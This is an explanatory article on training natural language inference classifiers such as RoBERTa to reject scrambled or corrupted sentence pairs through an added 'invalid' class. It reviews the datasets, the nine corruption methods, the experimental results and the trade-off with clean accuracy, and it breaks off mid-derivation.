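# Training natural language inference models to reject corrupted inputs with an invalid class

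## Sentence pairs, classifiers and nine ways to corrupt an input

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Researchers have long treated the task as a test of language understanding because it requires little beyond knowing what the two sentences mean.

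If someone scrambles the hypothesis into nonsense, an NLI model still returns one of its three labels, usually with high confidence. A possible remedy is to scramble some of the training examples, mark them "invalid", and train the model with that fourth label so that it can reject such inputs. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) tested this remedy, among others, in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*. They first had to decide what counts as nonsense for an NLI model and how to produce it in bulk, and both decisions depend on what the data look like and how the model assigns a label.

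### Where the sentence pairs come from

Training an NLI model takes hundreds of thousands of labeled sentence pairs. The first collection on that scale was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how it was built. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field," used in the instructions, a worker could answer that there are animals outdoors (entailment), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral) or that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction).

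About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs in this way. For roughly a tenth of them, four more workers labeled each pair, and the label chosen by at least three of the five people became the gold label, which researchers treat as the correct answer when scoring a model. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and about 2% had no majority label. So even for ordinary sentences, the correct label is decided by majority vote, and workers disagreed most over the neutral label.

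Photo captions are short and literal, which makes SNLI fairly easy. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) therefore introduced a second corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, with 433,000 pairs from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. Its premises average 22.3 words, against 14.1 in SNLI. Only five of the genres appear in the training set. The "matched" evaluation examples come from those five and the "mismatched" ones from the other five, so a drop in performance from matched to mismatched examples shows how much a model depends on familiar kinds of text. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still uses both corpora to evaluate large language models.

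### From a sentence pair to three probabilities

The classifiers are fine-tuned encoders. An encoder is a neural network that turns each token of a text (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on both the token and the surrounding text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder in two stages. In pretraining, they picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, replaced most of them with a placeholder, and trained the network to predict the original tokens from the text on both sides. In fine-tuning, they added a small output layer to the network for a particular task and continued training on labelled examples of that task.

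For NLI the two sentences go in as a single sequence, with a separator between them and a special token at the front that stands for no word. Every word of the hypothesis can thus influence the vectors of the premise, and the other way round. The output layer reads only the final vector of the token at the front, which has 768 entries in the base-size model. It multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row of weights per label, 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights in all, and obtains one score $l_c$ for each label $c$, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the three logits into probabilities:

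$$p_c = \frac{e^{l_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{l_{c'}}}$$

Fine-tuning adjusts these weights, together with all the others in the network, so as to raise the probability of the correct label.

Suppose the logits are 3 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradiction. Their exponentials are 20.09, 1 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The three probabilities add up to 1 for any input, so the largest can never fall below one third. Subtracting the same number, such as 10, from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged because the common factor cancels. An input that yields low scores for every label can therefore produce the same probabilities as one that yields a high score for entailment.

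At its most uncertain, a softmax classifier splits probability almost evenly between the labels, and the usual procedure still reports whichever label is slightly ahead. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) notes that the softmax function "by construction" cannot return the answer "none of the known classes". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) had earlier traced the same problem to the closed list of classes from which a network has to choose. Both papers concern image classifiers, but those end in the same softmax layer.

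The main model of Gupta and colleagues is RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's architecture but pretrained it for longer, in bigger batches and on about ten times as much text. They also gave it a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces built from bytes, which can encode any text without an "unknown" token. The software therefore accepts even a shuffled sentence or a row of word fragments as input. After three passes over the training data, the base-size RoBERTa correctly labelled 87.31% of the matched MNLI validation examples and 90.87% of those in SNLI.

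### Inputs to which no label applies

Let $X$ be the set of possible inputs, $Y$ the set of labels, and $f$ an oracle, a hypothetical function that always gives the correct label of an input. A transformation $\pi$ takes an input $x$ and returns another input of the same form, $x' = \pi(x)$. Gupta and colleagues call the transformation destructive, or a corruption in plainer terms, when $f(x')$ is undefined, meaning that no label in $Y$ can apply to $x'$.

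For NLI, they argue that a hypothesis whose words are in random order carries no information that could support entailment or contradiction. They say it is not neutral either, because a neutral hypothesis is a sentence whose truth the premise leaves open, and randomly ordered words do not form a sentence. The transformed pair therefore falls outside the task, even though it still fits the interface (two strings in, one label out).

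The step about neutral is open to dispute. Williams and colleagues describe a neutral hypothesis as one that is neither necessarily true nor necessarily false given the premise. Gibberish fits that description, so "neutral" could be a sensible answer to a scrambled hypothesis. But the crowd workers were asked for a sentence that *might be correct* about the situation, and a list of words in alphabetical order cannot be correct about anything. The neutral hypotheses in the training data were all written to that instruction, so the stricter reading fits the data better, and under it scrambled hypotheses need an extra label.

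Most earlier work on altered inputs studied changes that leave the input with a correct answer. Sometimes that answer should stay the same. A true paraphrase of a film review should keep its sentiment label, and in much of the research on adversarial examples, an attacker looks for a small edit that flips the prediction without changing the correct answer. Other edits, such as negating the hypothesis, change the correct label in a known direction. A destructive transformation leaves the input with no correct answer, so an unchanged prediction, which is desirable after a synonym swap, is a problem after a shuffle. Gupta and colleagues avoid the word "perturbation" because it suggests a small change.

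The definition is strict, and real procedures usually meet it, but not always. Reversing the words of "dogs chase cats" produces "cats chase dogs", a good English sentence with a definite label. Such cases become rare as sentences get longer, and SNLI hypotheses are typically around seven words long. The paper also states that chaining two destructive transformations always gives another destructive transformation. This is not true in general, since reversing a sentence twice restores it, but the claim is harmless as a practical guide to combining transformations such as sorting and deleting words.

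### The nine transformations

The nine procedures need no new data. Each rewrites one of the texts in an existing example, which for NLI is normally the hypothesis. The procedures fall into three families according to what they leave intact.

The first family keeps the words and destroys their order. On their conference poster Gupta and colleagues work with the hypothesis "The men are experts when it comes to electronics." Sort puts the tokens in alphabetical order:

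> are comes electronics experts it men the to when .

Reverse writes the sequence backwards, so it starts with the full stop and "electronics" and ends with "men the". Shuffle puts the tokens in random order and repeats this until no token is followed by the same token as in the original. "To men comes the when are it electronics experts" would be allowed because it contains none of the original pairs, such as "the men" or "comes to".

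CopySort replaces the hypothesis with a copy of the premise whose words are sorted alphabetically. Given the premise "In reviewing this history, it's important to make some crucial distinctions", the new hypothesis would read "crucial distinctions history important in it's make reviewing some this to", apart from possible differences in punctuation. Earlier researchers had found that NLI models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. CopySort tests this tendency directly, because every word of the new hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

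The second family removes or replaces tokens, and it uses the model itself to decide which. The obvious way to measure how much a token matters is to delete it, run the model again and see how far the output moves, but this takes one run per token. Gupta and colleagues use a cheaper approximation. Let $t_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, the vector that represents it at the model's input, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The score of the token is

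$$s_i = t_i^{\top}\,\nabla_{t_i}\mathcal{L}$$

The gradient $\nabla_{t_i}\mathcal{L}$ describes how the loss responds to a tiny change in the embedding. Multiplying it by the embedding gives a linear estimate of how much the loss depends on that embedding being present. A single backward pass computes the gradients for every token. The tokens are then ranked by score, with higher scores counting as more important, and three of the transformations alter the bottom 50%. Drop deletes these tokens, Repeat overwrites them with one of the most important tokens, and Replace overwrites them with random entries from the vocabulary.

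The poster's gradient-based version of the electronics sentence appears to be a case of Replace:

> the best are ora suit can comes to beans .

Five of the original's ten tokens, counting the full stop, have changed: "men", "experts", "when", "it" and "electronics". ("Ora" looks like a word fragment from RoBERTa's vocabulary.) With the same ranking, Drop would leave "the are comes to" and a full stop. Repeat would replace the five tokens with the highest-scoring remaining one. If that were "comes", the result would begin "the comes are comes comes comes comes to".

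Surprisingly, "men", "experts" and "electronics" rank among the least important words in that sentence, possibly because of the sign of the score. Removing a token is roughly equivalent to shrinking its embedding to zero, which changes the loss by about $-s_i$. Removing a word that supports the correct label should raise the loss, so such a word should have a negative score. If the ranking uses the signed values, as in the printed formula, the bottom half will tend to contain the words the model relies on most. Ranking by absolute value would not have this effect. One example on a poster is not enough to show whether this happened. The corrupted sentence is nonsense either way, but the choice of ranking affects how much usable information survives in it.

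CopyOne uses the same scores to find the most important token of the premise and makes that token the whole hypothesis. The premise about reviewing history, for example, might be paired with the single word "distinctions".

The last procedure, phrase-based statistical machine translation (PBSMT), forms a family of its own. PBSMT is an older technique that learns from paired texts which phrases tend to correspond, then assembles a translation from those phrases, using a language model to favour likely word sequences. Gupta and colleagues used the Moses toolkit to "translate" premises into hypotheses. They trained a separate system for each label, including its language model, on only the pairs with that label. To corrupt a pair labelled entailment, they fed its premise to the entailment system and used the output as the new hypothesis.

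PBSMT makes use of words in NLI datasets that hint at the label. In SNLI, for instance, "animal" and "outdoors" are disproportionately common in entailed hypotheses, because a worker who has to write something certainly true about two dogs in a field will choose a general word. A translation system trained on one label learns such associations but has too little data to learn to write proper English. For the electronics example, it produced "two men are looking at in computer park". Unlike Sort, which keeps a sentence's exact words, PBSMT keeps the word patterns associated with its label, so a model that relies on those patterns should still predict the original label.

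### Do people find the results meaningless?

To test whether these procedures destroy meaning, Gupta and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge sentences as valid or invalid. Invalid meant incomprehensible and therefore meaningless. The workers saw 100 sentences sampled from the output of each transformation and 900 untouched sentences from the original validation sets. Three workers judged each sentence, and the paper uses the majority label.

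| Sentences | Judged invalid (%) |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 7.83 |
| Sort | 94.07 |
| Reverse | 95.59 |
| Shuffle | 94.20 |
| CopySort | 95.42 |
| Drop | 85.79 |
| Repeat | 100.00 |
| Replace | 91.21 |
| CopyOne | 100.00 |
| PBSMT | 79.92 |

A majority vote over 100 sentences can only give a whole percentage, so decimals such as 94.07 do not quite match the described procedure. Shares of individual judgments with some answers missing would fit better. For example, 254 out of 270 is 94.07%. The broad result holds either way, because the gap between about 8% for ordinary sentences and 80% or more for every transformation is too wide to depend on the method of counting.

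The 7.83% for untouched text is also plausible. MNLI includes transcribed telephone conversations, and workers on both NLI corpora often left out punctuation, so some of the original text must look broken to a reader who sees it without context.

A perfect score for CopyOne is less conclusive than it seems because the workers judged whether a text was comprehensible, while the definition depends on whether any NLI label applies to the pair. Bowman and colleagues allowed bare noun phrases as hypotheses in SNLI, so if the premise is that two dogs are running through a field and CopyOne picks "dogs" as the hypothesis, there is some case for entailment, even though no worker would call the lone word a meaningful sentence. Answering "entailment" here is a more forgivable mistake than giving the same answer to a shuffled clause.

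PBSMT has a related but larger problem. About a fifth of the verdicts on its output were that it made sense, and one example shows why. The entailment system replaced the MNLI hypothesis "There is no clear beginning and end, it's a continuous cycle" with "The relationship of this is not a thing in the beginning", which is clumsy and vague but nearly grammatical. Gupta and colleagues describe the generated examples as ungrammatical and often out of context. Being out of context does not make a hypothesis invalid, though, because a readable sentence unrelated to its premise is an ordinary neutral example.

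This matters when the corrupted sentences are used as training data. Marking every PBSMT output as invalid will mislabel some sentences that people can read, as will marking every Drop output, to a lesser extent. A model that learned to reject all of them would be detecting something other than a lack of meaning, perhaps patterns typical of the translation system's output.

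## How models answer corrupted sentence pairs

Gupta and colleagues corrupted the validation sets with the nine transformations and used them to test models fine-tuned only on ordinary pairs. RoBERTa gave its chosen label a probability of about 95% on average, although even without an invalid class it could have shown uncertainty by spreading its probability evenly across the labels. For most transformations, it usually chose the same label as before the corruption.

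The models in this experiment and the related ones below are mostly encoders from 2018 to 2022, with some older recurrent networks. Researchers fine-tuned each model for a single task, so the results may not hold for later language models, some of which can unscramble a sentence.

### Agreement and confidence

Agreement is the share of examples whose predicted label stays the same after the corruption:

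$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(\pi(x_i)) = \hat{y}(x_i)\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the label the model predicts for input $x$, and the bracket is 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. This compares the model's prediction with its own earlier one, whether or not the earlier one was correct. CopySort and CopyOne need a different rule because their hypotheses come from the premise. For these two, Gupta and colleagues took "entail" as the default label and counted how often the model predicted it.

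Average confidence is the mean probability of the predicted label.

A model that picked labels at random would have an agreement of 33.3%. So, roughly, would a model that called every corrupted pair neutral, since about a third of its original predictions would have been neutral too. That second model could be completely confident in every answer, which is why agreement needs confidence beside it. (On CopySort and CopyOne it would score zero.)

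RoBERTa-base came nowhere near chance on most of the transformations:

| Transformation | Agreement on MNLI (%) | Agreement on SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sort | 79.1 | 82.6 |
| Reverse | 76.9 | 75.1 |
| Shuffle | 79.4 | 81.1 |
| CopySort | 90.5 | 81.3 |
| Drop | 69.4 | 72.7 |
| Repeat | 49.7 | 68.5 |
| Replace | 63.0 | 51.9 |
| CopyOne | 80.4 | 83.7 |
| PBSMT | 57.0 | 65.6 |

Its average confidence on the corrupted MNLI pairs was 94.63%, against 98.27% on the originals. For SNLI the figures were 92.46% and 98.38%.

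Corrupting a sentence pair can change a model's output very little. For one MNLI pair, RoBERTa gave entailment a probability of 0.99 before corruption and 0.97 after Sort put the words of the hypothesis in alphabetical order. If the other two labels share the remaining probability equally, the logit for entailment was about 5.3 higher than each of theirs before sorting and about 4.2 higher afterwards. A difference of zero would make all three labels equally likely. Sorting therefore reduced the difference in logits by about a fifth, which lowered the probability of entailment by only two percentage points after softmax.

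Agreement gives a lower bound on accuracy on the corrupted pairs. RoBERTa-base labelled 87.31% of the original MNLI pairs correctly, so at most 12.69% of pairs kept a wrong label after corruption. Shuffle left 79.4% of its labels unchanged, so at least 66.7% of the shuffled pairs received the label that crowd workers had given the intact pair.

The 90.5% for CopySort is the highest figure for MNLI and also the easiest to excuse. Anyone who unscrambles the new hypothesis gets the premise back, and every sentence entails itself. Repeat is harder to explain away because it overwrites half of the tokens and leaves no hidden sentence to recover. An agreement of 49.7% is what one would see if the model kept its answer in about a quarter of cases and guessed at random in the rest. (The same calculation for Shuffle gives 69%.)

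PBSMT, the translation system trained separately on each label, preserved more predictions on SNLI than on MNLI. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that the MNLI model relies less on words that happen to go with a label. Some of the preserved predictions are probably legitimate answers, because people could make sense of about a fifth of the PBSMT output.

### Larger models, recurrent models and a hundred scrambles per pair

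Using a larger model did not help. Averaged over the nine transformations on MNLI, agreement was 67.1% for BERT-base and 69.0% for BERT-large, and 71.7% for RoBERTa-base and 73.5% for RoBERTa-large. The pretraining task also made little difference. ELECTRA is pretrained to spot words that another network has replaced, which is close to the skill needed here, but its agreement was still 68.8%.

Gupta and colleagues also tested two recurrent networks, both versions of a model called ESIM. Their average agreements were 73.5% and 75.8%, slightly worse than RoBERTa-base. Recurrent networks might be expected to be more sensitive to shuffling, because they process a sentence one word at a time and word order affects every step.

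In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) scrambled both sentences of each pair 100 times, requiring only that no word keep its original position. For 98.7% of the MNLI pairs, RoBERTa-large gave the correct label to at least one of the 100 versions. This is a weak test, because a program that picked one of three labels at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries (with probability $1-(2/3)^{100}$). Sinha and colleagues note in a footnote that the measure approaches 100% as the number of tries grows.

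A better guide is the average share of scrambled versions that received the correct label. Among pairs that RoBERTa-large had originally labelled correctly, this share was 70.7%. A model that ignored word order would score 100%, because scrambling removes no words. Scrambling changed only about three in ten of RoBERTa-large's answers on these pairs. InferSent, an older recurrent model, reached 84.2%, so it was closer to ignoring word order. However, the older networks were less confident than the encoders on scrambled text. Results were similar on a Chinese corpus, so a quirk of English is unlikely to be the cause.

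### What people make of the same pairs

Gupta and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers 450 corrupted pairs, 50 for each transformation, and asked them to reconstruct the text as best they could, then choose an NLI label. The workers chose the original label for 35% of the corrupted pairs, compared with 77% of intact pairs. With 450 pairs, 35% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

The lower bound calculated above for Shuffle, when calculated for all seven transformations scored against the original label, averages 55%. RoBERTa was therefore well ahead of the workers at recovering the original labels from corrupted pairs. But the workers' 35% covers all nine procedures, including several that delete or overwrite half of the words, so it doesn't show how well people do when only the word order is lost. The workers were also ten points behind RoBERTa on ordinary pairs.

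Sinha and colleagues recruited two NLI experts to label 200 MNLI pairs that were corrupted only by scrambling the word order. One expert labelled 58% correctly and the other 38%. RoBERTa-large labelled all 200 correctly, but the researchers had picked scrambles on which it succeeded, so its perfect score doesn't show how much better it is than the experts. The gap between the experts is more interesting, because it shows that at least one person could recover many labels from scrambled words.

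### Training on corrupted text

Gupta and colleagues then reversed the experiment. They fine-tuned RoBERTa only on shuffled examples, which kept their original labels, and tested it on ordinary ones. On MNLI it labelled 84.56% correctly, compared with 87.31% after normal training. On SNLI it reached 89.44%, compared with 90.87%. (The table with the shuffled results prints 90.70% as the normal SNLI figure, apparently a slip, since the paper's list of baseline results gives that value for a different dataset.)

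Shuffling clearly left some information about the label in the hypothesis, because otherwise fine-tuning would have had little to learn from. What the model learned also worked on ordinary sentences. However, RoBERTa had seen normal English throughout its pretraining and could have drawn on that at test time.

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa from scratch on sentences with randomly ordered words, then fine-tuned it on normal MNLI pairs. It reached 82.64% accuracy, against 86.08% for a model trained the same way on ordered text. Fine-tuning on shuffled pairs still gave more than 80% accuracy.

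Removing words did more damage than moving them, at least at test time. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, deleted whole word classes from the data and measured the accuracy of RoBERTa-base on MNLI, which was 87.89% without any deletion:

| Words removed | From training data only (%) | From test data only (%) | From both (%) |
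|---|---|---|---|
| All nouns | 85.64 | 72.85 | 77.46 |
| All verbs | 86.95 | 77.61 | 80.32 |

A model fine-tuned on text without nouns lost about two points on ordinary test pairs. A model trained normally still labeled nearly three quarters of the pairs correctly after every noun was removed. This may be partly because RoBERTa can fill in the gaps, since it was pretrained to predict hidden words. Talman and colleagues tested this on a paraphrase dataset, where RoBERTa correctly predicted a hidden noun 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact and 14.7% of the time when all the other nouns were missing too. For verbs, the rates were 66.4% and 31.1%. Predicting the missing words helps, but at these rates it can hardly restore most of the missing text.

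### Word order that survives shuffling

Part of the apparent indifference to order may come from incomplete shuffling. In *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022) examined the models pretrained on shuffled text. They left the networks unchanged and trained a simple classifier on the vectors of two words to predict which came first in the normal sentence. With 2,000 training examples, the classifier was right 81.5% of the time for the ordinary model, 66.0% for the one pretrained on shuffled words, and 50.4%, about chance, for a model without position embeddings (the vectors that mark each token's place). The network had evidently learned something about normal order from shuffled text.

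The main leak arose because the researchers shuffled whole words before splitting them into the pieces that RoBERTa processes. The pieces of a long word stayed together in the right order, so the model could learn from them that neighbouring positions belong together.

Some neighbouring words also stay together by chance when a sentence is shuffled. In a random ordering of $n$ words, each originally adjacent pair has a $1/n$ chance of staying adjacent in the same order. There are $n-1$ such pairs, so the average number that survive is $(n-1)/n$, which is close to one whatever the sentence length. That is about one of six pairs in a seven-word hypothesis but one of 21 in a 22-word premise, so short sentences keep a larger share of their order. Abdou and colleagues found traces of order even when they shuffled the word pieces themselves, because some words are more common in short sentences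 than in long ones.

Incomplete shuffling is probably not much of a problem for the NLI results, though it is a bigger one for claims about pretraining. The Shuffle transformation never leaves originally adjacent words next to each other, and agreement was still 79.4%. The experiment with 100 scrambles per pair did allow some adjacent words to stay together, but the encoders still gave the correct label about 66% of the time on the versions that kept the fewest together.

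### Shortcuts, or words that carry the label

Gupta and colleagues attribute the small effect of the corruptions to shortcuts, which are associations in the training data that predict the label without being evidence for it, such as the link between negation words and contradiction. A model that relies on these cues doesn't need a well-formed sentence, which would explain the small effect. The CopyOne result is consistent with this, as RoBERTa predicted entailment for 80.4% of MNLI pairs in which the whole hypothesis was one word from the premise.

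An alternative explanation is that the words often carry enough legitimate information to settle the label. In one of the MNLI pairs that RoBERTa-large still labelled as entailment, the premise is about boats that "lie within feet of the fashionable bars and restaurants", and the hypothesis is that there are boats close to bars and restaurants. In alphabetical order, the hypothesis reads "and are bars boats close restaurants there to". There is really only one sensible way to put those words together, and a reader who finds it has good reason to answer "entailment". *Out of Order* (2020), a study of word order across several language tasks, cites earlier findings that people can also disregard word order when one interpretation is much more plausible than the others.

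Later work gives this explanation some support. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, measured how much information word order adds to the words in a sentence. The less it added, the more often models gave the same answer before and after scrambling. The effect varied by task. Predictions hardly ever changed in sentiment classification, but on RTE, a much older entailment dataset, consistency fell to near chance for the examples where word order added the most information. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) concludes more broadly, from experiments with the text generator GPT-2, that an unordered set of tokens carries almost as much information as the sequence.

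Abdou and colleagues add that some tasks do depend on word order. Pretraining on shuffled words lowered scores by 3.3 points on average across the common benchmark tasks that include MNLI, and by 8.1 points on a group of harder tasks. In one of the harder tasks, a model has to work out who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". It can't do this without knowing who did the explaining.

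Both explanations are probably right for some pairs, but agreement scores cannot distinguish between them, because a shortcut that happens to work and a correct reconstruction produce the same label. In 2024, *Word Order and World Knowledge* still described these explanations as not widely validated.

If the model relied on a shortcut, its answer to a scrambled pair was right only by accident, and rejecting the pair loses nothing of value. If the words settle the label even when scrambled, the pair still has a correct answer, so the transformation is not destructive in the strict sense. Training the model to say "invalid" then teaches it to reject a pair it could have labeled correctly. A developer may well want that as a precaution, for instance because garbled text suggests a fault upstream.

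For some pairs, the label can't be recovered after corruption. With the premise "A dog bit a man", for example, the hypothesis could be "The dog bit the man" or "The man bit the dog". Sort turns both hypotheses into "bit dog man the the", so neither a reader nor a model can tell which was the original. The boats example and the dog example would both be labeled "invalid" in training, although that label is clearly correct only for the dog example.

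## Adding the invalid class and its cost on ordinary inputs

After training with the invalid class, RoBERTa-base marked between 95% and almost 100% of the corrupted validation examples as invalid, depending on the dataset. Its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test examples that receive the correct task label, held steady on one dataset and fell on four others, by up to 1.9 percentage points.

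### The recipe

Gupta and colleagues start from the baseline, RoBERTa-base trained for three passes over the ordinary training data. They sample half of the training set, apply all nine transformations to the sampled examples and label the results "invalid". They add a fourth output to the model and continue training on the ordinary and corrupted examples together.

Because the corrupted examples come from the same pairs as the ordinary ones, the model can't separate them by topic. If the sample includes the hypothesis "The men are experts when it comes to electronics", the training data will contain it intact, in alphabetical order, backwards and shuffled. All four versions have the same words, so a model that ignored word order could not tell the valid one from the other three. The Repeat and Replace corruptions are easier to spot because they leave repeated words or stray fragments.

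The fourth output adds 768 weights to the 2,304 already in the output layer. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is the label in the training data, which can now be "invalid". A corrupted example contributes 0.11 to the loss if the model assigns "invalid" a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it assigns 0.1.

Adding a fourth output makes the overall level of the three task logits matter, whereas the probabilities from three outputs depend only on the differences between the logits. With the earlier logits of 3 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradiction, and an invalid logit of 0, entailment has a probability of 0.895 and "invalid" 0.045. If the three task logits all drop by 5 and the invalid logit stays at 0, entailment falls to 0.118 and "invalid" rises to 0.874, although the ratios between the task probabilities stay the same.

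If every sampled example goes through all nine transformations, sampling half the training set yields 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 invalid examples for each clean one. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 392,702 training pairs for MNLI. Half of these would produce about 1.77 million corrupted pairs, bringing the total to 2.16 million. "Invalid" would account for 82% of the training data and each NLI label for about 6%, so a model could reach 82% training accuracy by marking every input as invalid.

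Training collapsed when the data contained too many examples from the gradient-based transformations (Drop, Repeat, Replace and CopyOne), so Gupta and colleagues cut the sample to 40% or 30%. That would lower the ratio of invalid to valid examples to 3.6 or 2.7 to 1 if the cut applied to all nine transformations. The number of invalid examples can't fully explain the collapse, because the four transformations that keep the words but destroy their order add just as many.

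The appendix also gives two different lengths for the extra training, three epochs (passes over the data) in one passage and two in another. For MNLI at the full ratio, the model would train on 4.3 million examples in two epochs or 6.5 million in three, compared with 1.2 million in the original fine-tuning. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to try both lengths.

### Accuracy before and after

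Besides the two NLI corpora, Gupta and colleagues tested the method on three datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks. In QQP, the model has to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. MRPC is the same task with sentences from online news. In SST-2, the model has to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Change (points) | Corrupted examples detected (%) |
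|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.31 | 85.44 | −1.87 | 97.10 |
| SNLI | 90.87 | 90.88 | +0.01 | 98.41 |
| QQP | 90.70 | 90.08 | −0.62 | 95.24 |
| MRPC | 89.46 | 88.73 | −0.73 | 99.78 |
| SST-2 | 94.04 | 92.78 | −1.26 | 96.35 |

The number of transformations varied by dataset. CopySort and CopyOne need a pair of texts, so SST-2 had only seven transformations, or 3.5 invalid examples per clean one at the full sample. MRPC was too small to train the translation system, so it had eight, or four invalid examples per clean one.

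The detection rates are a large improvement, since the baseline could not reject any input. But the corrupted test examples came from the same procedures as the corrupted training examples, which is the easiest case. On their poster, Gupta and colleagues rank the extra class above the two other remedies they tried, thresholding and entropic regularization.

In their abstract, Gupta and colleagues claim that models trained this way can be robust "without a drop in performance". This is true of SNLI, where the accuracies differ by one example in 10,000, but accuracy on MNLI fell by 1.87 points. On the 9,815 validation pairs that TensorFlow lists for MNLI, the percentages correspond to 8,569 correct answers before the extra training and 8,386 after it. The scores of two equally good models tested on separate random samples of this size would typically differ by about half a point, so chance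 in the choice of test examples is a poor explanation for the drop. It is even less plausible here because both models answered the same pairs, which usually makes the comparison more precise.

The drop on QQP is smaller, at 0.62 points, but it is about three times the typical chance difference of about 0.2 points for a dataset with 40,430 validation examples. MRPC and SST-2 are too small to tell whether their drops are due to chance. The model got three fewer of MRPC's 408 validation examples right and 11 fewer of SST-2's 872, while typical chance differences are about 2.2 points on MRPC and 1.2 on SST-2.

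A drop of one or two points looks larger as a share of the errors. On MNLI, errors rose by 15%, from 1,246 to 1,429. Adding the invalid class reduced clean MNLI accuracy about two thirds as much as fine-tuning RoBERTa only on shuffled text, which had lowered it by 2.75 points. Many developers would still accept this drop in return for a detection rate of 97%, but the abstract should have mentioned it.

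It is also unclear how much of the change comes from the invalid class. The retrained model had two or three more passes over the clean examples than the baseline, and longer fine-tuning alone can raise or lower accuracy. A fairer comparison would give the baseline the same number of extra passes without corrupted examples.

Accuracy can also vary with the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the training examples. Gupta and colleagues give one accuracy per dataset for the retrained model and no variation across seeds. A single run can be misleading, as Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) showed in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, where they trained image classifiers with an extra class for unrelated images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories, one run reached an accuracy of 77.61% with the extra class, against 77.16% without it. Five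 runs with different seeds averaged 77.30%, with a standard deviation of 0.35, so most of the apparent gain was probably luck. If RoBERTa varies about as much between runs, the seed could explain the changes on QQP and MRPC, but the drop on MNLI is too large.

### False rejections and wrong labels

After the retraining, the model can get an ordinary pair wrong by giving it the wrong NLI label or by marking it as invalid. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many errors are of each kind, and the figures in the table aren't enough to work it out.

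The number of false rejections on MNLI could be anything from zero to all 1,429 errors, or 14.6% of the ordinary pairs. The net loss of 183 correct answers doesn't set an upper limit, because rejecting a pair that the baseline had mislabelled doesn't lower accuracy, and gains on other pairs can offset correct answers lost to false rejections.

A wrong label usually goes unnoticed, whereas software can pass a rejected input to a person or ask the user to rephrase it. Lower accuracy might therefore be acceptable if the model rejected some pairs it would otherwise have mislabeled. But frequent false rejections make the invalid label less informative. Suppose that one input in 100 is corrupted. Out of 10,000 inputs, a model with the MNLI detection rate would catch 97 of the 100 corrupted ones. If it also rejected 1.87% of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, it would add 185 false alarms, and only about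 a third of the rejected inputs would be corrupted. With a false rejection rate of 0.2%, 83% would be corrupted.

Ignoring the fourth output and taking the most probable of the three NLI labels could separate the two errors. If accuracy on MNLI returned to 87.31%, false rejections would account for the entire net loss. If it stayed near 85.44%, the extra training would have made the model worse at NLI itself.

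Some false rejections might be defensible. In the validity test, crowd workers judged 7.83% of the untouched sentences to be incomprehensible. A model that agreed with the workers and rejected those sentences would lose accuracy.

Conversely, the detection rate probably includes corrupted sentences that people can still understand. Averaged over the nine transformations, the workers judged 92.9% of the corrupted sentences invalid, while the model marked 97.1% of the corrupted MNLI examples as invalid. If the workers' sample is representative of MNLI, about 7% of the corrupted sentences made sense to people, and the model rejected more than half of these, even if all of the 2.9% it missed were readable. This fits the earlier suspicion that the model learns to recognise the output of the nine transformations, including readable output, rather than a lack of meaning.

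### What an ideal classifier learns

This follows from the training objective. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of drawing the input $x$ from the clean data and $q(x)$ the probability of drawing it from the corrupted data. For continuous inputs such as images, these are densities. Let $a$ be the invalid share of the training set, so $a = 4.5/5.5 = 0.818$ in the full recipe. Let $p(y|x)$ be the probability that a clean input $x$ has the task label $y$.

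In the training data, the input $x$ then appears with the label "invalid" at a rate of $a\,q(x)$ and with the label $y$ at a rate of $(1-a)\,p(x)\,p(y|x)$. Call these rates $w_c$, one for each of the four labels. The expected cross-entropy at $x$ is

$$-\sum_c w_c \log P(c|x)$$

and among all sets of probabilities that add up to 1, the one that minimises this sum is $P(c|x) = w_c / \sum_{c'} w_{c'}$. The ideal classifier simply reproduces how often each label goes with $x$ in training. Inserting the rates gives

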